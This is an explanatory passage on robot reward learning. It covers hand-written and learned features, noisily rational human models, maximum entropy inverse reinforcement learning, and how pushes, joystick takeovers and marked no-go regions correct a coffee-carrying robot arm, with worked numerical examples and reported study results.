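# Hand-written and learned features in robot reward learning, and what human corrections cost

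## What are reward features, and why do robots use them?

In reward learning, a robot infers what people want from what they do. The robot has a reward function, which scores its behaviour, and it picks the motion that scores highest. People provide evidence about what the score should be by showing the robot the task, pushing its arm, or choosing between two motions. Many of these robots compute the score from features, which are measurable aspects of the task, such as the distance between a cup and a laptop, rather than directly from camera pixels or joint angles. An expert can write the features by hand before anyone uses the robot. Robots can also learn them from data or from users, and language models can generate them. How the features are produced affects how much human input the robot needs and which preferences it can learn.

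A common example in the field is a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee past a laptop. The owner wants the robot to keep the cup away from the laptop in case the coffee spills. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) use this scene to introduce the problem in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, and variants appear in papers from 2017 to the autumn of 2026.

### The cup, the laptop and the score

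A state is a description of the scene at one instant, such as the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the cup and the laptop. A trajectory is the sequence of states (and, where they matter, actions) in one execution of the task. In the coffee simulation built for *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a trajectory has 21 waypoints. Each waypoint lists the arm's configuration and the position and rotation of every joint, but the owner thinks about almost none of these numbers.

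A feature is a function that turns a state or trajectory into one number measuring one aspect of the task. Merker and colleagues treat four as relevant to the coffee task: horizontal distance to the laptop, height above the table, horizontal distance to the person, and how upright the cup is. A reward weight is the number that sets how much a feature counts and in which direction. In the linear case, the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum:

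R(τ) = θ·Φ(τ) = θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + …

Here τ is the trajectory, Φ(τ) is the list of feature totals added up over its states, and θ is the list of weights.

This example has two features, distance from the laptop and height, and two trajectories of three states each. Trajectory A goes straight over the laptop. Trajectory B goes around the laptop but has to go over a stack of books.

| Trajectory | Laptop distance (m) | Total | Height (m) | Total |
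|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, over the laptop | 0.4, 0.0, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B, around it | 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose the owner's weights are +2 for laptop distance and −1 for height, since a cup that falls from higher up makes a bigger mess. Then A scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0 and B scores 2 × 1.1 − 1 × 0.8 = 1.4, so the robot goes around. If the weights are +1 and −2 instead, A scores −0.4 and B −0.5, so the robot carries the coffee over the keyboard.

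Multiplying every weight by ten would change neither decision. Only the direction of the weight vector matters, so a reward with n features has n − 1 unknowns (Shi and Knox, 2026, *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*). With two features, the robot's one unknown is roughly how much extra height the owner will accept for a given distance from the laptop.

### People who are roughly right

Inverse reinforcement learning is the inference of a reward function from behaviour, usually demonstrations. In a demonstration, a person performs the whole task with the robot, perhaps by moving its arm by hand or steering it with a joystick. A correction is human input that changes what the robot is doing or is about to do, such as a push that moves the arm away from a laptop. In a comparison, the person chooses between two trajectories that the robot presents.

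These look like different kinds of data, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula can cover them. Each is a choice from a set of options. In a comparison the options are in plain view; in a demonstration they are all the trajectories the person could have shown and didn't. The person tends to choose well, but not always:

P(τ | θ) ∝ exp(β R(τ))

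This is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality. The probability of a choice grows exponentially with its reward, and β sets how sharply it grows. For the owner with weights +2 and −1, B's reward is 0.4 higher than A's. At β = 0, the owner is equally likely to pick A or B. At β = 1, the owner picks B about 60% of the time, and at β = 10, about 98%. As β goes to infinity, the owner never errs, so every choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen trajectory must score at least as high as every alternative.

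Since β multiplies the weights, researchers cannot tell from the data whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. They therefore constrain either β or the weights, for instance by setting β to 1 or capping the length of the weight vector.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form by assuming that a person's choices are, on average, within some tolerance of the best option. Of all the choice distributions that meet this condition, the exponential one has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger tolerance gives a lower β.

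*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls this model standard, but objects that a fixed β treats human error as uniform noise when some of it is systematic bias. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person who concentrates on keeping the coffee cup upright and lets it pass the laptop at widely varying distances. A robot that uses a single β will infer that the laptop hardly matters. Merker and colleagues instead give each feature its own β. But the laptop's β and weight enter the formula only as a product, so the robot can't tell from the data whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it, and has to ask.

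If a designer must guess β, guessing too low seems safer than guessing too high. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in tests on gridworlds (simulated maps made of squares), slightly underestimating the expert's rationality gave better results than overestimating it.

### Matching the totals

The model gives the probability of behaviour if the weights are known. Learning infers the weights from behaviour, but demonstrations do not determine them uniquely. If all the weights are zero, for example, every trajectory is optimal, including the one the person demonstrated.

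*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a robot can do as well as the person teaching it without learning that person's weights. A linear reward depends on a trajectory only through its feature totals, so if the robot's average totals equal the person's, its average reward also equals the person's, whatever the true weights are.

But many different mixtures of behaviour can match the same totals. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) chose the mixture with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the match allows and so adds no preference beyond what the match requires. For tasks without random outcomes, this mixture is given by the noisily rational formula with β set to 1.

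The robot starts with a guess at the weights and computes the average feature totals it would expect if that guess were right. It then compares these with the average totals in the demonstrations, raising the weight of any feature that is higher in the demonstrations and lowering the weight of any that is lower. It repeats this until the two averages match for every feature.

Suppose A and B are the only trajectories available, and the owner demonstrates B nine times and A once. The demonstrated averages are 1.07 for laptop distance and 0.78 for height. With both weights at zero, the robot's model predicts A and B equally often, so its predicted averages are 0.95 and 0.70. The demonstrated averages are higher by 0.12 and 0.08, so both weights increase. They settle at about 5.1 and 3.4, where the model predicts B nine times in ten and its averages match the demonstrated ones.

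The laptop weight has the right sign, but the height weight has the wrong one. The route around the laptop happened to pass over the books, so the robot inferred that the owner likes the cup held high. Weights of 8 and −1 would fit the ten demonstrations just as well. A third route that goes around the laptop and stays low would distinguish between the two pairs of weights.

Real tasks have far more than two trajectories, and the expected totals take the most computation. Ziebart and colleagues computed them for a road network by passing probabilities backwards and forwards through it. For a robot arm, the exact sum is infeasible to compute, so Bobu and colleagues estimate it from trajectories sampled under the current guess at the reward.

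### What a short list saves

The confusion over the books involved two features, and it gets much worse without a feature list. Bobu and colleagues note that a single demonstration of a cup travelling around a laptop could mean that the person wants to protect the laptop, wants the cup upright, or just likes curved paths. A robot that learns from the raw state has to consider all of these explanations, along with countless others that no person would think of, and it needs large and varied data to rule out the wrong ones.

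A short list of features rules out most possible reward functions before anyone has shown the robot anything. This leaves a small space of weights, and every input narrows it further. If a person chooses B over A and the choice is taken at face value, 0.3θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ cannot be negative, which rules out half of all possible weight vectors. Shi and Knox use methods that pick each comparison to split the remaining region near its middle. The number of comparisons needed then grows as n log κ, where n is the number of features and κ rises with the precision the designer asks for.

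Demonstrations narrow down the possible reward weights faster than comparisons or corrections, at least at first. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated learner five inputs of one kind at a time. Five demonstrations left the smallest region of possible weights, because each demonstration sets what the person did against many alternatives, while a comparison or correction supplies one constraint. With unlimited input, comparisons left the least ambiguity. People give messier input than simulated teachers do. In a 2019 post about combining demonstrations and comparisons, Stanford AI Lab described an experienced user whose joystick demonstration was choppy and stopped short of the goal. Its researchers treat comparisons as more accurate than demonstrations but less informative.

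Abbeel and Ng put a figure on the saving for demonstrations. The number that is enough to guarantee near-expert performance grows with k log k, where k is the number of features, and the number of states does not appear in the formula at all. They tried the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, which they divided into 64 blocks with one feature per block. It came close to the expert with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied the expert's actions. When they also told it which blocks carried any reward, it needed fewer still. In a driving simulator with 15 features, two minutes of driving were enough for it to pick up a style, including one that consisted of hitting as many cars as possible. (They judged the driving by eye and by its feature totals, since there was no true reward to score it against.)

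Ziebart and colleagues studied a larger problem, predicting the routes of taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They had GPS records from 25 drivers and a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They described each route with 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, their model predicted routes that shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%. The best competing method for learning the drivers' preferences reached 77.7%, so the maximum entropy principle accounts for about one point of the gain.

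### What it costs

The feature list also limits what the robot can learn, because two trajectories with the same feature totals always get the same reward. If the list contains only laptop distance and height, but the owner also cares whether the cup stays upright, no choice of weights will separate a level cup from a tilted one, so the robot can't learn this preference from any number of demonstrations.

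Bobu and colleagues observe that this limit holds whether the robot adds the features up or feeds them to a neural network, because the missing information is not in the input either way. A longer list of features helps. Abbeel and Ng note that a linear reward can express any reward function if every pair of state and action has its own feature. But k is then enormous, and using features no longer reduces the amount of data the robot needs.

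They also show that the robot's performance falls in proportion to what the features leave out. If the list misses only a small part of the true reward at every state, the robot does only a little worse than the expert. This is reassuring for small omissions but much less so for one as large as the laptop, and hand-written lists do have omissions that large.

### From 2004 to 2026

Early work accepted this trade-off. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes several of the founding papers as using weighted sums of hand-selected features. It says such rewards generalise better than a separate value for each state and transfer to new scenarios that share the same features. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues applied the linear reward to a robot arm working beside a person. Their three tasks were to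 keep a cup upright, to keep it close to the table and to keep it away from a laptop. They assumed that the right features were given, and treated a person's pushes as evidence about the weights. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gleave and Toyer called a descendant of Ziebart's method the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

Deep networks have learned rewards from raw states for about a decade, but the weighted sum of features is still in regular use. Both of the 2026 papers by Merker and colleagues use it, as do Larian and colleagues. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) also uses it, on the grounds that a robot adapting on the job sees too little data to search a large space of rewards. Shi and Knox add that people can read a linear reward, and that cutting up a region of weights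 geometrically works only if the reward is linear. Linearity is less restrictive than it sounds because the features themselves can be as nonlinear as needed. For example, a feature can measure distance to the laptop only within 30 centimetres.

The way researchers obtain features has changed since 2004, when Abbeel and Ng assumed the features were known and left their automatic construction to future work. Merker and colleagues list hand-crafting as one option, alongside learning features from data and extracting them from a large language model.

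## How do pushes, joystick takeovers and marked regions correct a robot?

A robot can have the right features but give them the wrong weights. Its owner usually finds out partway through a task, for example when the arm carries coffee straight towards a laptop. The owner can push the arm aside, take over with a joystick, or mark the space around the laptop as off limits. Any of these will protect the laptop this time, but they give the robot different information, so they have different effects on how it carries the next cup.

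### Pushing the arm

Kinesthetic guidance means moving a robot's body by hand to show or correct a motion, and a push is its briefest form. Arms that work near people usually allow pushes through impedance control, in which the motors act like a spring and damper tying the arm to its planned path. The arm gives way when pushed and returns to the path when released, so an owner who wants it to carry a cup clear of a laptop has to hold it aside until it has passed the laptop, and has to repeat the correction for the next cup.

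Bajcsy and colleagues argued in 2017 that this wastes information. The robot was following the best path it could find under its reward function, so if a person pushes it off that path, the reward function is probably wrong. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the method. Calculating exactly what a push implies about the weights would take far too long while someone is pushing the arm, so the robot keeps a single best guess at the weights instead of a probability for every possible set. It also plans as if nobody will push it again, so that it never relies on the person to steer.

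A push is a force at one instant, but features are totals over a whole trajectory. The robot therefore has to guess which trajectory the person had in mind:

τ_H = τ + μA⁻¹a_H

τ is the planned trajectory, and a_H lists the person's force at each waypoint, which is zero except where they pushed. The number μ sets how far a given force shifts the path, and the matrix A sets how the shift spreads to waypoints the person didn't touch. For example, a path might have five waypoints with both ends fixed, and A might penalise abrupt changes from one waypoint to the next. The rows of A for the three movable waypoints are then (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 2). A push that moves the middle waypoint by 10 centimetres moves each of its neighbours by 5. If A did not link the waypoints, only the middle one would move, leaving a spike in the path.

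The robot then looks for weights that would explain why someone prefers τ_H to τ. It uses the noisily rational model, with a penalty for the person's effort:

P(τ_H | τ, θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(τ_H) − λ‖τ_H − τ‖²)

To turn this into a true probability, the robot would have to add up the right-hand side over every trajectory the person might have wanted. Losey and colleagues approximate that sum near the current plan. The only part left that depends on the weights is the difference in reward between the two paths, θ·(Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ)). Larger weights could increase this difference without limit, so they also penalise moving far from the old weights. The robot picks the θ that maximises

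θ·(Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ)) − ‖θ − θ_old‖² / 2α

and setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ))

As with demonstrations, a feature gains weight if the correction raised its total and loses weight if the correction lowered it. The learning rate α also reflects how uncertain the old weights were, because a small α puts a large penalty on any change to them.

Suppose the robot has two features, height and closeness to the laptop. An owner who wants to protect the laptop gives closeness a negative weight. The robot starts with weights of (−1, 0), so it avoids height and ignores the laptop. Its plan has feature totals of (2, 6). The owner's push moves the cup well away from the laptop and lifts it a little, which changes the totals to (3, 2). The difference is (1, −4), and adding α = 0.1 times this to the old weights gives (−0.9, −0.4).

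| Path | Height | Closeness | Score with old weights | Score with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's plan | 2 | 6 | −2.0 | −4.2 |
| Pushed path | 3 | 2 | −3.0 | −3.5 |

Before the push, the robot rated its own plan higher, and now it rates the pushed path higher. It then searches for the best path under the new weights rather than simply following the pushed one. The new path may be lower than the pushed one or further from the laptop. If it still passes too close, the owner can push again. The arm resists pushes throughout, and Losey and colleagues keep this resistance on purpose, because without it people can't feel where the robot plans to go.

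The update adds the difference because the robot maximises a reward. Some papers treat the weighted sum as a cost to minimise, as Bajcsy and colleagues did in their experiments. Every weight then has the opposite sign, and the update subtracts the difference. The same push would take the weights from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.4), and the robot would move in the same way.

### What a push leaves behind

The new weights still govern the robot's motion after the push ends, so a robot that has learned to avoid one laptop will also go around a second one further along the table. A robot that only bends its path under the force can't do this. Losey and colleagues simulated both robots on a coffee task with a laptop. The learning robot avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections. The other robot needed more, since each correction repaired only the stretch of path around it. They also measured how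 much their approximations reduced performance by comparing the method with a slower one that keeps a full probability distribution over the weights. Regret, the reward lost compared with the ideal path, was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for the slow one on a normalised scale.

Bajcsy and colleagues then had ten people try the method on a real arm with seven joints. Each person did the cup, table and laptop tasks twice with the learning robot and twice with ordinary impedance control. With the learning robot, people used less force and spent less of each 15-second motion pushing, and the arm's path came closer to the target (p < 0.0001 for all three). On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and 4.8 for working with them, against 1.7 and 1.8 for the ordinary robot. They did not find it more predictable, and one said that after a hard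 enough push it would seem to "fall into another mode".

These were favourable conditions for the robot. The experimenters chose the target behaviour and showed it to the participants beforehand, and all ten participants had technical backgrounds. Each task used just two features, path length and one other, and only the other feature's weight needed correcting, so the robot never had to work out which feature a push was about.

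### Learning one feature at a time

That problem appears as soon as the robot has several features that a push can change, because it is hard to push a seven-jointed arm and change only one. Someone who pulls the cup down towards the table may also tip it, and the update above will then lower the weight on keeping it upright. In the worked example, the owner wanted the cup away from the laptop, but the push also raised it, so the weight on height went from −1 to −0.9. Ten such pushes would bring the weight to zero.

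Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that a person means to correct one feature at any given moment. In principle, the robot works out how changing each feature's weight would alter its best path, and picks the feature whose effect best matches the push. That takes too long to compute in real time, so they also assume that changing a feature's weight mainly changes that feature's own total. The robot then finds the feature that the push changed most and updates only that feature's weight. In the example, closeness changed by 4 and height by 1, so the new weights are (−1, −0.4). The robot still prefers the pushed path, now by −3.8 to −4.4, and the weight on height is unchanged.

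The rule depends on how the designer scales the features. If the designer recorded height in units a tenth as large, the same push would change height by 10 and closeness by 4, and the robot would update the wrong weight. Losey and colleagues scale all their features to have the same sensitivity, which takes some knowledge of the task.

When a simulated person corrected the robot perfectly, it made no difference whether the robot updated one feature or all of them. A clumsier simulated person wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their own body while lowering it. On average, this person had to correct the robot for 5.24 timesteps when it updated all features and 3.56 when it updated only one. Much of the extra correction was spent undoing what the early pushes had accidentally taught the robot.

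Results with real people were more mixed. Twelve participants, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, corrected an arm whose features were path length, distance to the table and the angle of the cup. The table weight was wrong in both tasks, and the cup-angle weight was also wrong in one. When both weights were wrong, the one-feature rule ended with weights much closer to the true ones (p < 0.0001). When only the table weight was wrong, the rule protected the cup's angle better but learned the table distance worse (p < 0.001), probably because some pushes meant for the table changed the cup's angle more, and the robot then discarded the part of the push that concerned the table.

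In both tasks, the one-feature rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. But they did not push for less time or with less force, and the paths the arm followed were about equally good overall. The rule improves what the robot has learned by the end more than it reduces the person's work. The experimenters also told participants which features the robot knew about and which rule it was using, which an ordinary owner might not know.

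Pushes have other limits. The deformation formula moves a path through space, so it gives the robot no good way to learn that the owner wants the cup to travel more slowly. The update also treats each push as separate evidence, although a person may push the arm up and then sideways as one correction. Finally, the method needs a list of features to start from. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) avoids this by fitting a neural network to people's physical input, but this leaves a far larger space of rewards to search.

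### Taking over with a joystick

Teleoperation means controlling a robot through a device, such as a joystick, a virtual-reality controller, or a leader arm, which is a replica of the robot's arm whose movements the real arm copies. In a takeover, the person watches the robot work, takes control when something goes wrong, and hands it back afterwards. For example, the owner might watch the robot carry the coffee towards the laptop for three seconds, then grab the joystick, steer a wobbly loop around the keyboard and let go.

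In the simplest use of that loop, the robot records what it saw and what the person did at each moment, and adds this demonstration to its training data. Many such robots learn a policy by copying people and have no explicit reward function. A policy is a function that maps what the robot senses directly to its next action.

A robot that learns by copying complete demonstrations rarely sees how to recover from mistakes, because skilled demonstrators rarely make any. Once it drifts a little off course, it is in a situation that its training data don't cover, where it is likely to make a bigger error. Takeovers begin in those situations, so they can show the robot how to recover. A family of methods called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, alternates between running the policy, collecting corrections and training on all the data so far. In the version most relevant here, the person decides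 when to step in.

The hardware often makes it difficult to take over from a robot. Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoboCopilot* that joysticks and virtual-reality controllers give the operator no sense of the forces on the robot or the limits of its joints. Leader arms work better for detailed tasks, but they normally go limp or stay where the operator left them while the robot runs by itself. An operator who grabs one in an emergency may find it in a completely different position from the robot's arm.

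Their system puts motors in the leader arms. While the policy controls the robot, the motors keep the leader arms in the same pose as the robot's arms, so the operator can take over at any moment from that pose. The robot's arms then follow the leader arms. Each arm pulls on the other like a spring, with the pull on the operator's side scaled down, so the operator feels when the robot touches something without carrying its full weight.

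Wu and colleagues tested this on a two-armed mobile robot that put metal beams into a bin and, in a harder task, drove them to a more distant bin. They started each policy with 10 or 12 complete demonstrations, then added either more demonstrations or runs with takeovers. For the takeover data, they compared a policy they kept updating during collection with one they trained from scratch at the end.

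| Task | Total runs | Complete demonstrations | Takeovers, updated as collected | Takeovers, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 24 | 61.1% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Picking | 36 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 77.7% |
| Transport | 15 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Transport | 20 | 58.3% | 75.0% | 91.7% |

Takeovers beat complete demonstrations every time, although some of the gaps are small. The picking test used 18 beam placements, so the 11-point lead with 36 runs amounts to two more beams in the bin. Part of the advantage may also come from the choice of starting positions rather than the takeovers themselves. In the transport task, operators noticed where the policy failed and set up more runs from those positions, which people recording demonstrations in advance can't do.

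Wu and colleagues also tested a longer task in a toy kitchen, where the robot had to open a spring-loaded door, pick up a tomato, put it in a pot and turn the right dial. The robot never completed all four parts with 45 complete demonstrations, but did so 30% of the time with 45 runs including takeovers. People had operated the robot for only 52% of the recorded steps in those runs, though someone still had to watch the rest. Wu and colleagues list the need for continual supervision by a skilled operator and the cost of custom parts as limits of the system.

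The lasting effect of this kind of takeover is a changed policy. If the owner of the coffee robot steers it around the laptop often enough, the robot will get better at avoiding the laptop from similar positions. But it has no weight for laptops that anyone could inspect, adjust or combine with other preferences.

### A takeover as a comparison

If the robot treats the owner's loop as a demonstration, it treats even the wobbles as good behaviour. The owner saw where the robot was going and replaced the rest of its plan, so a safer conclusion is that the replacement was probably better. In the notation used for pushes, θ·(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)) is probably positive. This holds even if the owner is bad with a joystick, because a clumsy route around the laptop can still be better than a smooth one over it.

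The timing of a correction is also informative. The owner let the robot carry on for three seconds before stopping it, so the first part of the motion was presumably tolerable but getting worse in some way. Earlier researchers had used whether a person intervened as evidence about the robot's behaviour. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, went further by turning the moments leading up to an intervention into separate comparisons.

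They used 876 corrections from an earlier experiment, in which 120 people supervised a seven-jointed arm as it picked up and put down objects. From each correction, they built two sets of comparisons. The first is based on how the person corrected the robot. They lined up the corrected path with the plan it replaced at 30 points, and ranked the corrected state above the planned one at each point. The second is based on when the person stepped in. They assumed that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse before the intervention, so they ranked each moment above the one after it. They also tried assuming that the behaviour first improves and then deteriorates.

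They then trained models to give states scores that agree with these rankings. The models' inputs were features such as how directly the arm was moving towards a possible goal, how much progress it had made, and how clearly its motion revealed where it was going. They couldn't observe a person's true scores, so they tested the models on where the person wanted the object to go and how many seconds remained before the person would step in, both of which they could check.

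How people corrected the robot was most useful for finding the goal. A neural network trained on the point-by-point comparisons had an average error of 0.073, measured by KL divergence, where zero is a perfect match with the target. Comparing the two paths only as wholes gave an error of 0.703. The steady-decline comparisons gave 0.159 on this task, but they were best at predicting when the intervention would happen, missing by 0.94 seconds on average, against 1.18 for the point-by-point comparisons. When Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the order of the scores before an intervention, predictions got worse for five of the six models in their final comparison. This suggests that the predictions depended on a trend in the scores and not just on low scores.

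A model trained on both kinds of comparison did well on both tasks, including with people whose corrections were not in its training data. It did not significantly outperform a model trained on the better single source for either task, so the advantage of combining them is that one model can handle both tasks.

Wang and Fitzgerald also tried a linear model, which adds up the same features with fixed weights, as reward learning often does. The point-by-point error rose from 0.073 to 1.574. The features contained enough information to find the goal, but the weighted sum lost most of it.

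This evidence is limited because Wang and Fitzgerald also used the true goals to train the models, so the models did not learn from the comparisons alone. Every motion in their data ended in a correction, so the models learned to predict how soon someone would intervene but not whether anyone would. They have not yet used the learned scores to control a robot, so nobody knows whether people would have to correct such a robot less often.

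A robot can also misread the timing of a takeover. An owner who looks up from a phone and sees the cup above the keyboard will intervene late, and a nervous owner will intervene early. If the robot assumes that timing reflects only the owner's preferences, it will conclude that the first owner doesn't mind coffee near the laptop. Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022) note in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* that joystick and kinesthetic corrections usually need a person's undivided attention. Evidence from timing depends on that attention more than any other kind of evidence does.

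### Marking the workspace

An owner who doesn't want to watch the robot constantly can mark the workspace in advance. A spatial label is a region, boundary or path that a person marks as forbidden, required or preferred. The oldest technology for this is the virtual fixture, which Rosenberg described in 1993 as an aid for people operating robots remotely. *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation* (Abbott, Marayong and Okamura, 2007) compares a virtual fixture to a ruler, which helps a person draw a straighter line than they could freehand. The fixture provides similar guidance through software.

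Some virtual fixtures guide the tool along a path or surface, and others keep it out of a forbidden region. *Active Constraints/Virtual Fixtures* (Bowyer, Davies and Rodriguez y Baena, 2014) surveys the methods and divides the work into three steps. First, someone defines the constraint, for example by drawing a circle around the laptop. Second, while the robot moves, the controller evaluates the constraint by checking where the cup is relative to the circle. Third, the controller enforces the constraint by changing how the robot responds.

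How a robot enforces a forbidden region depends on how easily a person can push its joints around. If they move easily, the controller can create a virtual wall that pushes back in proportion to how far the tool has entered the region. Some intrusion is unavoidable, because the wall exerts no force until the tool enters it. Stiffer robots measure the operator's force and move at a speed proportional to it. Their controller can cancel the part of the motion that points into the region, so the tool slides along the edge.

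Fixtures are especially useful when the operator can't react in time. *Model-based telerobotic control with virtual fixtures for satellite servicing tasks* (Xia, Leonard and colleagues, 2013) designs them for operators on the ground who control a robot in orbit with a delay of several seconds. By the time such an operator sees the arm approaching a fragile part and pulls the joystick back, the arm may already have hit the part. *Augmented Reality Environment with Virtual Fixtures for Robotic Telemanipulation in Space* (Xia, Leonard and colleagues) lets operators design the fixtures themselves in augmented reality, on the console of a modified surgical robot. The operator sees and feels the constraint immediately, and the same constraint applies to the distant robot when the commands arrive.

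Sharma and colleagues list work of this kind as a way of correcting robots, alongside joysticks and kinesthetic guidance. The comparison needs some care. In most of the fixture literature a person is steering, and the fixture corrects the person's hand. The coffee robot plans its own path, so the marked region has to enter its planning, which a designer can arrange by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

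R′(τ) = R(τ) − k Σ max(0, r − d)

The sum runs over the states of the trajectory, r is the radius of the marked circle, and d is the cup's distance from its centre. States outside the circle add nothing to the penalty, and states inside it add more the closer the cup is to the centre. The constant k sets how strong the penalty is.

In the first section, a robot with weights of +1 for laptop distance and −2 for height scored trajectory A at −0.4 and trajectory B at −0.5, so it chose A and went over the keyboard. Now the owner draws a circle with a radius of 0.3 metres around the laptop. A passes over the centre, 0.3 metres inside the circle, while B only touches the edge. If k is 10, A's score falls by 3 to −3.4, B's stays at −0.5, and the robot goes around the laptop. Any k above about 0.33 would also send it around. An infinite k forbids the region completely, which is safest for the laptop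 but leaves the robot stuck if every route crosses the circle.

A strict region also hinders people if it is in the wrong place. Abbott, Marayong and Okamura describe an experiment in which people used a surgical robot to trace a curve with strong guidance, weak guidance or none. Guidance made them more accurate on the curve. But when they had to leave the curve to reach a target or avoid an obstacle, they had to work against the guidance, and stronger guidance made them significantly slower and slightly less accurate.

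Recent work tries to reduce the labour of drawing fixtures by hand. *SlicerROS2* (2025) connects robots to 3D Slicer, a program for viewing and marking up medical images. A surgeon could outline a tumour or a vital structure on a scan, and the software could send the robot the distance from the tool to the outlined surface as the basis for a fixture. The paper presents this as a possible use and doesn't measure how well it works. *A Unified Framework for Probabilistic Dynamic-, Trajectory- and Vision-based Virtual Fixtures* (2025) blends several fixtures that are active at once and lets the robot follow a guidance path by itself. *Learning Geometry-Aware Virtual Fixtures From Sparse Demonstrations* (2026) learns fixtures from a few demonstrations.

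### What a marked region leaves out

In the coffee example, the circle changed the robot's path but left its weights at +1 and −2. If the owner moves the laptop to the other end of the table, the robot will go around the empty circle and carry the coffee over the keyboard. A designer can attach the circle to the laptop so that they move together, but then someone has to decide that the owner drew the circle because of the laptop.

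A robot can't tell from a marked region why its owner drew it. Suppose the owner circles a laptop to stop the robot from carrying coffee over it. The owner may have done so because coffee ruins electronics, because the fan blows hot air at the cup, or because a child's painting is drying next to the keyboard. The robot should take the same path with the coffee in each case, but the reason affects what it should do with other objects and at later times. If the worry is spilled coffee, the robot can carry a dry sponge straight across. If it is the wet painting, the robot should keep the sponge away too, but only until the paint dries. A robot that has only the circle will treat every object the same way until someone removes the circle. One advantage of spoken and typed corrections is that the owner can give the reason.

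If the robot has a feature for closeness to the laptop, a push works better, because the new weight applies wherever the laptop is. Without that feature, the robot will attribute the push to whatever feature did change, perhaps height, and learn something false. With a circle, the owner can protect the painting even though no designer thought of paintings, because the robot only needs to know where the circle is. But circles only work for preferences about places, so the owner can't use one to teach the robot to keep the cup upright.

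## Why can hand-written features fail to express what a person wants?

Suppose the designer of the coffee robot never thought of laptops, so height above the table is the robot's only feature. The height weight starts at −1, so the robot carries the cup low. The owner gives the same push as in the last section, which moves the cup well away from the laptop and lifts it a little. The push raises the height total from 2 to 3, and with a learning rate of 0.1, the height weight rises from −1 to −0.9.

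The robot cannot register that the cup also moved away from the laptop. Its reward still favors the lowest path, so it plans the same route over the keyboard, and the owner has to push again.

| Identical pushes so far | Height weight | Path the robot prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | Lowest |
| 1 | −0.9 | Lowest |
| 5 | −0.5 | Lowest |
| 10 | 0 | None |
| 11 | +0.1 | Highest |

After ten pushes, the robot is indifferent to height and has learned nothing about laptops. After one more, it will carry the coffee as high as it can, which the owner never wanted. The errors all go in the same direction, so more teaching makes the reward worse. If the owner were just clumsy, the errors would tend to cancel, because some pushes would raise the cup and others would lower it. Updating only the feature that changed most doesn't help, because height is the only feature.

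A robot's feature set is misspecified when no choice of weights gives the reward its owner has in mind. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) produced this failure on a real robot arm in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. The robot had a feature for distance to the table but none for the angle of the cup. When a person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, the robot changed its weight on table distance, and its path began to oscillate. In a study with 12 participants, a robot that learned from every push ended up further from the target behaviour than one that learned less from pushes its features couldn't explain (p = 0.001).

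Demonstrations can mislead a robot in a less obvious way. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm from a shelf to a table, past a laptop, while keeping the coffee away from their own bodies. The robot had a feature for the laptop but none for the person. Some routes also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred from one of them, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Such a robot could behave well for weeks and then carry coffee too close to someone after the laptop is moved or the person sits in a different chair.

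### Missing, irrelevant and badly drawn features

A designer can write a longer list to avoid omissions, but irrelevant features cause trouble too. Suppose the list includes closeness to the laptop and closeness to a lamp beside it. A push that reduces the first by 4 and the second by 3 gives them weights of −0.4 and −0.3. This does no harm while the lamp stays beside the laptop, but if someone moves the lamp to the other end of the table, the robot will detour around it. Bobu and Peng note in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* that irrelevant features would be harmless if they were unrelated to the relevant ones, but in real rooms the two are often related.

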